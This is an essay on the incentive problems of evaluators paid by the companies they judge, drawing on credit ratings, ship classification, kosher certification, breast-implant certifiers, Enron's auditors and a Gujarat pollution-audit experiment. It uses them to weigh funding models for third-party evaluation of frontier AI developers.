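An issuer can get an inflated rating even if every agency is honest. Suppose a security deserves a score of 60, and each agency is equally likely to score it 50 or 70. A single agency's score is right on average. If the issuer consults two agencies and publishes only the better score, it publishes a 70 unless both agencies give a 50, which happens one time in four. The published score then averages 65. With four agencies, it averages nearly 69.

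Skreta and Veldkamp use this reasoning to explain why the trouble appeared so long after issuers began paying. Honest agencies give a simple bond nearly the same rating, so the issuer gains little by shopping around. But if a security is harder to judge and each agency is equally likely to score it 40 or 80, consulting two agencies and publishing the higher score raises the average published score from 60 to 70. An issuer may gain, then, by making its securities more complicated. More competition among agencies does not help, because it gives the issuer more scores to choose from.

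Investors who know that the issuer consulted two agencies can allow for the bias, but according to *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, they often can't tell whether a missing rating was bad or never requested. A rule requiring issuers to publish every rating would solve this in theory, but an agency can give its opinion informally before anybody calls it a rating, and after a bad result the issuer can alter the security slightly so that the old rating no longer applies.

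Researchers disagree about how much ratings shopping contributed to the collapse. *The Credit Rating Crisis* found that slices rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, which suggests that some issuers had hidden a worse opinion. By contrast, *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2012), which studied 2,790 CDOs with data that ran further into the crisis, found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one.

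Griffin and colleagues concluded that the agencies were mostly copying each other's leniency. They had both agencies' assumptions for 724 deals. Where Moody's assumptions supported a AAA slice ten per cent larger than S&P's did, S&P typically approved a slice about four per cent beyond what its own model supported. Competition between two agencies was therefore enough to make ratings more lenient. The agency that had been more worried about a deal at the start later downgraded it further, so its analysts' doubts had been sound but had not affected the original rating.

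### Did reputation hold for ordinary bonds?

Defenders of the agencies say mortgage securities were an exception. The Global Treasurer's *Judging the Accuracy of Credit Ratings* (2013) argues that ratings should be judged by how well they match defaults over time, and that ratings of companies and governments passed this test throughout the crisis. Over many decades, lower-rated bonds have defaulted more often than higher-rated ones.

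This is evidence that the ratings were useful, and few AI evaluators could offer anything like it. But it is a weak test for favouritism, because AA bonds would still default less often than BBB bonds even if an agency moved a fifth of its A bonds up to AA. An agency could also produce a good match by copying market prices, which would add no information.

Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, devised a sharper test using corporate loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's rating. Under a $2.25 billion credit line that Disney took out in 2005, a cut from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, but a cut to A− would have cost it up to about $225,000 a year. Because a one-grade cut can cost a company nothing at one time and a lot at another, the test can compare how an agency treats the same client in both situations.

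The agencies were less willing to downgrade a company when a downgrade would cost it more. A one-standard-deviation increase in that cost reduced the chance of a downgrade from about 2.6 per cent a quarter to about 1.9 per cent, a fall of 26 per cent. The effect was stronger for clients that were likely to be more profitable. Downgrades that did happen came later. Herpfer and Maturana tested whether the companies had merely hidden bad news by looking at borrowers hit by a collapse in commodity prices, which nobody could have hidden, and found the same reluctance.

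The study found no improvement after Moody's and S&P settled with the American government over their mortgage ratings and renewed their promises of impartiality. The behaviour was largely stable from 2001 to 2016. The banks that made the loans seem to have understood the problem, because they charged more for loans on which a downgrade would be costly. They also sold those loans sooner, and the later buyers did not demand the same extra return.

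Fees do not explain every late downgrade. The agencies kept Enron at investment grade until five days before it went bankrupt in 2001, but they had been slow to react since at least the 1930s, when investors paid for the ratings. Investors dislike frequent rating changes that force them to trade, which gives agencies a reason to wait. For ordinary bonds, the agencies' concern for their reputation kept their favouritism towards paying companies modest but did not eliminate it.

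### A rival that investors paid

A few small agencies kept selling ratings to investors. One of them, Egan-Jones, gradually began rating companies that S&P already rated. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...*, compared S&P's ratings of these companies before and after Egan-Jones began covering them.

The sample had 588 companies between 1999 and 2011. CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating* (2014), a digest of the study, reports that S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to changes in default risk once Egan-Jones covered the same company. Share prices also fell further when S&P announced a downgrade, so investors were learning more from its downgrades. S&P seems to have reacted only where Egan-Jones had given the lower rating. This fits Xia's explanation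 that a stricter public rating of the same company made S&P's leniency easier to notice, which corresponds to a higher *p* in the inequality.

Egan-Jones may have picked companies to rate just as investors were becoming interested in them, when S&P would have paid closer attention anyway. Xia used several methods to rule this out, and closer attention alone would hardly explain why the effect differed depending on the direction in which the two agencies disagreed. By contrast, earlier research found that ratings from Moody's and S&P became more generous and less informative as Fitch, which charges issuers, gained market share.

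Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that charge issuers. They found that neither way of charging produced stricter or more accurate ratings overall. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. S&P is far larger, and its clients give it unpublished information. Egan-Jones was most useful as a check on S&P.

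The investor-paid model has not taken over the market either. Bongaerts (2019), in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, models the competition and finds that free riding by other investors is one of the things holding it back. The extra ratings are also wasteful in his model, because two agencies do the same work. But if Xia is right that an agency behaves differently when it is watched, that result leaves out much of the value of catching the first agency's mistakes.

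### From bonds to AI models

Frontier AI resembles the market for mortgage securities more than the market for ordinary bonds because there are only a few developers, so *F* is large for each one. Thousands of companies issue bonds, so S&P would lose little business by annoying almost any one of them, but an evaluator that lost one of the six companies in the White House accord might lose a sixth of its possible clients. Even for an evaluator that takes no fees, *F* includes the access it would lose.

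A large firm such as Accenture has more to lose from a scandal, because its consulting clients might leave as well. That argument works only if a scandal is likely, and careless verdicts on rare dangers, like the one to the water plants, usually go unnoticed. Bond ratings are easier to check. Suppose an agency says that each of 1,000 bonds has a 1 per cent chance of default, when the real chance is 3 per cent. About 30 bonds will default instead of 10, and everyone will see the mistake. Now suppose an evaluator says that each of 20 AI models has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster this year, when the real chance is again 3 per cent. There is a 54 per cent chance that no disaster happens, compared with 82 per cent if the evaluator had been right. Readers would learn very little from a year without a disaster, and by the next year the developers would be selling different models.

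This applies less to safeguards on public models. If an evaluator says a model will not help with hacking, thousands of strangers can test that claim on the day of release. Reputation should work fairly well there, but badly for models that developers use only internally.

An AI developer could easily shop for a favourable evaluation. It could invite three evaluators to run short trials, give a full contract to the most encouraging one and never mention the others. After a bad result, it could retrain the model a little and say, correctly, that the result concerned an earlier version. There are still few evaluators, which limits a developer's choice, but issuers shopped for ratings in the CDO market even though it had only two dominant agencies. A list of every outsider who had tested any version of the model would help readers more than another favourable report. Some reformers would go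 further and have a separate body assign the rater, so that the company couldn't shop for one or threaten to take its business elsewhere.

Compulsory evaluation carries the same danger as the SEC's 1975 rule, because a developer that needs an audit to comply with the Illinois law will need it even if nobody believes the result. The verifiers' licences in the July version of the FRONTIER Act could also have protected a few early firms from competition, as the SEC's list did.

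If ratings are no longer required, nobody might pay for them. Congress told the SEC to stop requiring ratings in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, and *De-regulating Markets for Financial Information* (Kurlat and Veldkamp, 2011) examined the argument that somebody would still pay for them if they were worth having. An issuer may not pay if it expects investors to buy the rating, and investors may not buy it if they can infer from the bond's price what others have learned. Private demand is even weaker for dangerous-capability tests than for bond ratings, so evaluators who run these tests probably need some kind of requirement. Lawmakers can at least reserve the power to reject a careless evaluator's reports, which would restore part of the *L* that guaranteed demand takes away.

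The Egan-Jones result suggests that evaluators like METR can be useful without replacing the ones developers pay. If METR and Accenture both examined the same Anthropic model and published separately, a lenient report from Accenture would be easier to spot. However, Egan-Jones could rate a company from its published accounts without permission, while METR can examine an unreleased model only as long as Anthropic gives it access.

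## What do other privately paid inspectors show?

Like credit rating agencies, many other inspectors charge the companies they judge. Shipowners pay for surveys of their ships, food makers for kosher certificates, manufacturers for safety certificates on medical devices, and listed companies for audits of their accounts. This arrangement, in which a company hires and pays its own evaluator, is usually called auditee-pays. It has worked well in some markets and very badly in others.

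One plausible explanation is that having auditees pay for their own inspections works where failures are easy to see, buyers can punish them, and certifiers have to pay for the damage. Four markets cannot prove this, but they differ enough to show which parts are doubtful.

### Ships

In the mid-eighteenth century, an insurer who wanted to know whether a ship was sound had to inspect it himself or trust second-hand reports. In 1760 a group that met at a London coffee house founded a society, later called Lloyd's Register, to inspect ships for them. Its surveyors graded ships, with A1 the highest grade, and according to Lloyd's Register, subscriptions to its annual book of ships paid for their work. Owners paid nothing to have a ship included. The University of Oxford's *The “A1” Reputation of the Lloyd’s Register of Shipping* explains that the society kept free riders out by fining subscribers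 who showed the book to anyone else.

Subscriber funding did not make the society impartial. Insurers dominated its committee, and in 1797 the society ruled that a ship built in London could stay in the first class for thirteen years, while an identical ship from another British port could stay for only eight. Shipowners started a rival book in response in 1799. Many ships appeared in both, and critics complained that neither society supervised its surveyors properly or applied the same standards in every port. By 1833 the insurers' book had lost an average of £500 a year for two decades and had 163 subscribers, while the shipowners' book had 75. The University of Oxford case study concludes that competition made classification less accurate, though its evidence is mostly complaints and cancelled subscriptions, not a count of wrecks.

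The societies merged in 1834 under a committee of eight insurers, eight merchants and eight shipowners. The subscription price fell from ten guineas to three, and the number of subscribers rose to 721. Their subscriptions would have brought in about £2,270 a year, and the four big London marine insurance companies added another £420. But the principal surveyor earned £500 and thirteen others earned £150 to £200 each, so subscriptions could barely have covered the surveyors' pay, which totaled between £2,450 and £3,100. Shipowners had good reason to make up the difference, because insurers charged less for ships built to the society's rules, and shipowners eventually paid for the surveys.

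To prevent favouritism, the merged society paid port surveyors three or four times what a skilled worker earned, forbade them to invest in ships they inspected, and moved them between ports so that they did not grow too close to local builders. It was also willing to offend owners. In the 1870s it threatened to remove overloaded ships from the register, and in 1878 the owners of a steamer sued it for suspending the ship's classification and lost. The judge said that the society's chief duty was "not to shipowners, but to the public", who relied on its verdicts.

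The testing of ships' cables shows what could happen when inspectors lacked such a reputation. In 1864 Parliament made cable testing compulsory, and less scrupulous testers soon appeared to meet the new demand. In 1871 the government turned to Lloyd's Register to do all the testing.

Competition also allowed class-hopping, in which an owner told to replace corroded steel could instead move the ship to a more lenient society. The tanker *Erika*, built in 1975, moved from the French society Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA in 1998. In December 1999, a few weeks after a RINA survey, the ship broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. French courts convicted RINA, the oil company Total, and the ship's owner and manager of pollution, and RINA shared liability for about €200 million in damages. France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

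American courts were much kinder to the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), which had classed the *Prestige*, a tanker that sank off Spain in November 2002 and spilled more than 60,000 tonnes of oil. Spain sued ABS for about $1 billion, but in 2012 an appeals court ruled that Spain had not produced enough evidence of recklessness. In an earlier case, a cruise line had paid ABS $85,000 to classify a ship, and sued for $264 million after the ship sank. The court in that case thought the gap between the fee and the claim was strong evidence that ABS had never agreed to take on such a liability.

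Both tankers polluted coasts whose residents had no say in choosing the surveyor. Class-hopping may explain the *Erika* spill but not the *Prestige* spill, because the *Prestige* had not left ABS for a more lenient society. When a ship changes societies, the main societies now require the new one to obtain the ship's survey history and see that overdue repairs are done. Government inspectors in European ports detain unsafe ships and publish figures on the societies that passed them, and the European Commission can fine a society up to 5 per cent of its turnover. Large tanker spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s, but double hulls and better navigation also helped.

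### Kosher food

In 1925 New York City's markets department estimated that 40 per cent of the meat sold there as kosher was not. Trade associations and consumer advocates put the figure between 50 and 65 per cent. By the late 1930s the city and state together had sixteen full-time kosher inspectors for 18,000 food businesses, or more than 1,100 each. Private certification was little better, because it came mainly from individual rabbis who supplemented small salaries with money paid directly by the companies they inspected.

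Lytton (2014) argues in *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* that kosher certification of factory-made food is now highly reliable, even though the food companies still pay for it. Companies pay the central office of the Orthodox Union (OU), the largest certification agency, and the office pays inspectors a fixed salary whether or not a product passes. The OU puts its symbol on the packet, so customers know whom to blame for a mistake. It certified 184 products for 37 companies in 1945 and now certifies about half a million products.

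Food makers pay for kosher certification because it increases sales. A marketing manager at Duncan Hines said that sales of its cake mix to ordinary shoppers rose 40 per cent in two months after OU certification. Menachem Lubinsky, a kosher marketing consultant, estimates that certification typically accounts for 2 to 20 per cent of a product's sales. Both men had reason to be enthusiastic, so their figures may be too high, but even 2 per cent of a national brand's sales would pay for many inspections.

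Cheating also became less profitable. A butcher has to pay for a specially trained slaughterer and for supervision of the meat until it is sold, and can save much of that by secretly selling ordinary meat at the kosher price. A factory can spread the cost of a few inspections over hundreds of thousands of packets, so breaking the rules saves it very little per packet.

Kosher certification agencies have a strong reason to check one another. Suppose one agency certifies vanilla extract and another certifies ice cream made with it. If the extract is not kosher, the ice cream isn't either, so the second agency looks closely at the first one's standards and inspections. The first agency may rely on the second in the same way for another product. A scandal at one agency also makes customers doubt the others. Five agencies control more than 80 per cent of the American market, which makes it easier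 for them to agree on standards and shun an unreliable certifier.

Only about 8 per cent of people who buy kosher food in America are religious Jews, but the most observant of them closely watch the agencies that certify it. If they see a dairy ingredient listed on a packet marked as free of milk, for example, they might call the agency's hotline. The agencies publish several alerts a month about their own mistakes. Many agency staff also believe that causing another Jew to eat non-kosher food is a serious sin, so they have a reason besides their pay to be careful.

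The OU investigates about 500 questionable uses of its symbol a year and acts on about 50, or one for every 10,000 products. These figures are its own and leave out undetected fraud. New York State's inspections are better evidence. Between 2005 and 2010 the state inspected nearly 900 factories more than 3,700 times, found only four violations and issued sixteen further warnings. These results do not prove that certification cut fraud from 40 per cent to almost nothing, because the 40 per cent estimate, from 1925, was about meat and the later figures are about factories, where there is less to gain from cheating.

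Meat remained harder to police. In 2013 a private investigator with a hidden camera filmed boxes arriving at Doheny, a kosher meat supplier in Los Angeles, while its supervisor was away. The agency that certified Doheny quickly lost some of its accounts to a rival and called in auditors from the OU to repair its reputation. The Forward presented this as the system working, which is fair as far as the punishment goes, but it took a private investigator to find the problem.

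Customers are much less alert in the same country's food-safety auditing. Shoppers cannot see salmonella and are unlikely to know who inspected the nuts in a peanut biscuit. A private auditing firm rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. Federal inspectors then found dead rodents and holes in the roof.

### Breast implants

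A European manufacturer of breast implants cannot sell them without a certificate from a notified body, a certifier that a government has authorised to check medical devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, one of the organisations that grew out of German boiler inspection. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007.

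From late 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper silicone gel that it had not declared. In 2004 it made about 20,000 implants, roughly as many as in the previous three years combined, and bought none of the approved gel. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records but did not invent purchases of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked the purchasing department that November and missed the discrepancy between production and recorded gel purchases. French health inspectors found the fraud in March 2010.

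These details come from *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), in which the Cour de cassation, France's highest court, upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duty of care. The lower court had found that PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so a surprise visit would have exposed them. TÜV Rheinland could also have asked the gel supplier how much it had delivered.

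The certifier had a reasonable defence. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, and had to do more only when evidence suggested that a device might break the rules. TÜV Rheinland argued that it had no such evidence. Finding the shortfall would have meant picking one gel from a long list of raw materials, estimating how much the implants needed, and allowing for old stock. TÜV Rheinland also pointed out that about 0.04 per cent of PIP's implants had ruptured between 2002 and 2007, about the same as for other manufacturers. The company calls itself a victim in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), and the French criminal courts did convict PIP's managers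 of defrauding it.

The defence is weakest on the gel purchases. Stock and rounding might explain a shortfall of a few per cent, but not a year of record production with no gel purchases. The rupture figures are more troubling, because they suggest that neither patients nor surgeons could have spotted a bad batch from how often the implants failed. A woman choosing implants had to rely on the certificate, and she learned that it was wrong only after the surgery.

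The lawsuits took more than a decade:

- In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable. In 2015 an appeal court cleared it, and hundreds of women had to pay back their damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).
- In 2018 the highest court overturned that decision. By then TÜV Rheinland had paid 5.7 million euros in the case, its lawyer told the Jersey Evening Post.
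- In February 2021 an appeal court upheld its liability in a larger case. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected 6,205 for lack of proof that they had received the certified model. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported an award of €3,000 each, or about €40 million in all.
- In May 2023 the highest court agreed that TÜV Rheinland had been at fault but sent the question of damages back to another court. The appeal court had held it responsible for implants from 2001 onwards, although the auditors could not have noticed the missing purchases until November 2004.

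The final bill could be much larger. Thirteen women won an average of €16,555 each in another 2023 case, their lawyers told Reuters (*Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). At that average, compensating 13,456 women would cost more than €220 million. French rulings in 2024 again held that the certifier could be liable, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026). German courts had taken the opposite view in cases before the 2017 European judgment, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

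A lawyer for TÜV Rheinland suggested to Euronews (2021) that the women were suing the company because PIP was bankrupt and TÜV Rheinland was not. That was surely part of the reason, and it is also an argument for making certifiers liable, because someone with money then has a reason to prevent fraud. But in 2004 nobody at TÜV Rheinland could have known that French judges would later expect it to compare gel purchases with production. Such an uncertain and distant penalty does little to change how carefully an auditor checks purchasing records. European law now requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years.

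### Company accounts

Since the 1930s, American law has required companies that sell shares to the public to have independent audits. The company pays the auditor, but its investors and lenders suffer if the auditor approves false accounts.

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron had moved debts and losses into partnerships that it kept off its own books. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Soon afterwards Andersen removed Carl Bass, an internal expert, from the Enron account. Bass had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and Enron had complained about him.

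Investors who had bet against Enron's shares and journalists began publicly questioning the company in 2001. That November, Enron admitted that it had overstated four years of profits by nearly $600 million, and in December it went bankrupt. Staff at Andersen, its auditor, had shredded documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people, had lost its clients and almost disappeared.

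Andersen signed Enron's accounts, although the usual argument about reputation implies that it should have refused. Enron's $52 million in fees was well under 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and the scandal destroyed the firm. But the Houston partners depended on those fees far more than the firm as a whole did, while a scandal would hurt partners and staff everywhere. A large firm's reputation protects the public only if head office can overrule the people who serve the client, and Andersen sided with Enron when Bass tried to overrule them.

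The threat of investor lawsuits did not deter Andersen either. By the time it eventually settled with Enron's shareholders, the firm had little money left, so they received only about $72.5 million of the tens of billions they had lost.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 let companies keep paying their own auditors but banned the auditors from selling them most kinds of consulting, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. Independent directors, not managers, now hire the auditor. The lead partner has to change every five years, and an auditor's employee has to wait a year before taking a senior finance job at a client, or the firm can't audit that client. Brundage and colleagues want similar waiting periods for AI auditors, in both directions. Congress also set up a regulator, funded mainly by a levy on listed companies, to inspect audit firms.

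Researchers have found less evidence that consulting harms audits than the scandal would suggest. In 2004 William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz compared companies that had to correct their accounts with similar ones that did not. They found no clear link between corrections and the fees auditors earned from designing financial systems or doing internal audits, two of the services that Congress had banned. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditors corrected their accounts less often. This could be because the auditors learned more about the company while advising it, or because careful companies bought more advice. Corrections are also an imperfect measure of audit quality, since a very lenient auditor may never demand one.

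The evidence for inspection is better. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms had left the market after the Act, and that they had been of lower quality than the firms that stayed. But the regulator's inspectors still found serious gaps in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 per cent. The inspectors deliberately choose many risky audits, and a gap means that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, though the accounts may still be correct. Even so, these rates are high for the most closely regulated private evaluators in the world after two decades of inspection.

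American financial auditors may not have a significant joint business with a company they audit. That rule would raise a question about Anthropic's agreement with Accenture, which began as Arthur Andersen's consulting arm. Accenture will evaluate Anthropic's models while running a joint business group with the company, and AI has no comparable rule to prevent this.

### Which conditions matter?

| | Ships | Kosher food | Breast implants | Company accounts |
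|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Shipowner | Food maker | Manufacturer | Listed company |
| Tied to | Insurance, trade and flag rules | Sales and shelf space | Permission to sell | Permission to sell shares |
| Who a false pass harms | Crews, cargo owners, coasts | Observant customers | Patients | Investors and lenders |
| How cheating comes to light | Port inspections, wrecks | Rival agencies, customers | Surprise government inspection | Whistle-blowers, journalists, bankruptcy |
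| Certifier's liability | Heavy in France, light in America | A last resort for the worst frauds | Heavy in France, but very late | Real, but limited by the firm's assets |
| Record | Useful, with serious failures | Good for factory food | Seven years of missed fraud | Mixed, with better oversight since 2002 |

The evidence best supports the explanation's points about visibility and buyers. Kosher certification has the best record, and the people who rely on it can most easily find mistakes and buy elsewhere. PIP's patients could do neither. Investors who distrust an auditor can sell their shares, but usually only after somebody else has found the problem.

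Liability seems to matter less. Lytton attributes the reliability of kosher certification mainly to market pressure and shared beliefs, with prosecutors and civil courts as a backstop for the worst frauds. TÜV Rheinland and Andersen both failed even though they could be sued. But liability might have worked better if TÜV Rheinland had known its duties in advance and had expected to pay within a year or two instead of after two decades.

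The choice of cases exaggerates the contrast, because Lytton chose kosher food as an example of success, and PIP and Enron are famous for their failures. Notified bodies have certified many thousands of devices, and most audits never make the news. Religious commitment may also explain part of the kosher record, but many religious customers were also buying meat sold as kosher in 1925, when fraud was widespread.

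AI evaluation meets these conditions only for some risks. Buyers can see and punish a wrong verdict about data leaks or a public model's safeguards, but they can seldom do so when the verdict is about a rare danger or a model that its developer uses only internally. The people most at risk in the water-plant example are not buyers.

Evaluators could check one another, as kosher agencies do. An airline's AI booking agent depends on a frontier model much as ice cream depends on vanilla extract. AIUC-1, the insurance-backed standard for agents, does not cover the underlying model. If the standard required the model to have its own certificate, and AIUC's backers had to pay for failures that came from the model, the backers would have reason to find out whether the model's evaluator was any good. This would work for faults that hurt the airline or its passengers, but not for a model that no customer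 uses.

The missing gel is a more useful lesson for those models. Suppose a developer gives its auditor a list of ten training runs that account for 60 per cent of the computing it bought last year, and ordinary use of its products accounts for another 25 per cent. The auditor should ask what happened to the remaining 15 per cent, and should get the total bought from the cloud company rather than from the developer's own records. An auditor who only checks whether the developer followed its written procedures, which is all TÜV Rheinland said its role required, might never ask about the remainder.

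Lawmakers could add liability more easily than the other conditions, but it works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose an evaluator could save $1 million by skipping part of a test, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of missing a fault that causes $10 billion of harm. Full liability would cost it $10 million on average, ten times what it saved. But an evaluator worth $50 million can lose no more than that, so its average loss would be only $50,000, and it would still save money by skipping that part. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a careless firm's accreditation. Such a body could act before a disaster. If it reviewed one evaluation in five and fined the evaluator $10 million for the skipped part, the average penalty would be $2 million, so running the full test would be cheaper.

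## Can developers fund evaluators without choosing them?

A company can pay for its own inspection without choosing the inspector if the money goes to someone else who does the hiring. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on whether this changes what inspectors report. It describes a two-year experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, run with the state's pollution regulator.

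### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A court-ordered scheme that began in 1996 required yearly environmental audits of Gujarat plants with a high potential to pollute. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, measure the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to both the plant and the regulator. The scheme already had some of the safeguards that AI reformers ask for. Auditors needed a certificate, which the regulator could withdraw for false reporting, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

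Audit prices suggested that these safeguards were failing. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. Some reports sold for as little as 10,000. At these prices, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed in the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

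1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. They sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

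Late in the second year the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants in the old system. For soot and dust in chimney gas, auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants as above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

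The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The size of the difference is uncertain because it depends partly on extremely high readings at a few plants in the old system. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the high readings were real.

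### Which change made the auditors honest?

The experiment tested the changes as a package, and 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. The changes also depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor paid from the pool would want to be known as lenient so that plants would choose him again. Without re-checks, he could keep the higher fee and still invent readings, or share the money with the plant.

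There are some clues about the effects of individual changes. Reported pollution in the new system fell through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when bonuses for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for them at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Auditors in the old system also seemed to report more accurately after a surprise re-check at one of their plants.

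Honest reports mattered because the regulator could act on them. It could close a plant or have its electricity and water cut off, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants in the study. It used these penalties mainly against the worst polluters. Plants at more than ten times the legal limit received a closure warning or lost their utilities over 70 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for plants less than 50 per cent above the limit. This probably explains why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. An honest report on a dangerous AI model may likewise change little if nobody can delay the model's release.

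The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment cannot show whether an industry would pay into one. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the re-checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

Re-checking an AI evaluation would be harder than re-checking a chimney. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers sometimes update a model while outsiders are still testing it, and the outsiders have limited ways to detect the change. A second evaluator who got a different score two weeks later might have tested a different model. The developer could avoid this by keeping a frozen copy. Even then, re-checks suit test scores better than judgements such as METR's view that Anthropic's risk report did not support its conclusion. Honest experts can disagree about such judgements, and an evaluator whose pay depended on matching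 the re-checker would have a reason to guess the re-checker's view.

### A fund, a clearinghouse and a set of conditions

Anthropic has said it would rather see evaluators paid from a pooled fund or by government than pay Accenture directly. Koivula and Tlaie had proposed such a fund in 2025. Leading AI companies would contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, mostly data centres and their chips. The fund would then choose and pay the evaluators. At the time, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would have paid about $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie thought this was similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits.

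Spending has risen a lot since then. Early in 2026 Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet, Google's parent, $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. At 0.05 per cent, Amazon would owe about $100 million, Alphabet $90 million and Meta a little over $60 million, or roughly $250 million in total. They would actually owe less, because the forecasts include spending on Amazon's warehouses and on data centres that serve other businesses.

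If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year including computing, $250 million would pay for 500. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that the main non-profits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred people working full-time on the safety of frontier AI. A fund of this size might therefore have trouble finding enough qualified people.

Capital spending is a poor basis for the charge, however, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies that pay for the data centres, and rent does not count as capital spending. At a rate of 0.05 per cent, a developer that bought $1 billion of equipment and rented $20 billion of computing would owe only $500,000. If the charge applied to spending on all computing, owned or rented, the same developer would owe $10.5 million.

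A second plan comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which proposes a federal body that would accredit and oversee private auditors, finance them partly through fees from developers that opt in, and assign one to each audit. The proposal is partly a response to recent Supreme Court decisions that, according to the memo, will make federal agencies less independent and less expert. But a clearinghouse under direct government oversight would face some of the same political pressure as an agency that did the testing itself.

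The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter that Bak-Coleman criticised, sets out conditions for evaluators working inside AI companies but does not choose between funding systems. Its more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, want these evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also want evaluators to have funding they can count on after an unflattering report. The letter gives AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations, as an example of how to write such conditions down, and names METR, SecureBio and Transluce as early adopters.

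A flat fee satisfies the ban on payment that depends on findings, but a developer can pay a flat fee this year and switch evaluators after a harsh report. Secure funding therefore matters more than the ban. A developer could provide it without a fund by paying several years' fees in advance into an account it can't draw on. The condition about other business is strict enough that Anthropic's joint business group with Accenture would probably break it. Gujarat's accuracy bonus would be acceptable, because auditors earned it for being right, whether the plant was clean or dirty.

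Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes industries, an industry-wide levy, or a mix of these. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they endorse none of the options because there is so little evidence about them. That caution seems right, since the best experiment concerned factory pollution rather than AI.

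### Two American precedents

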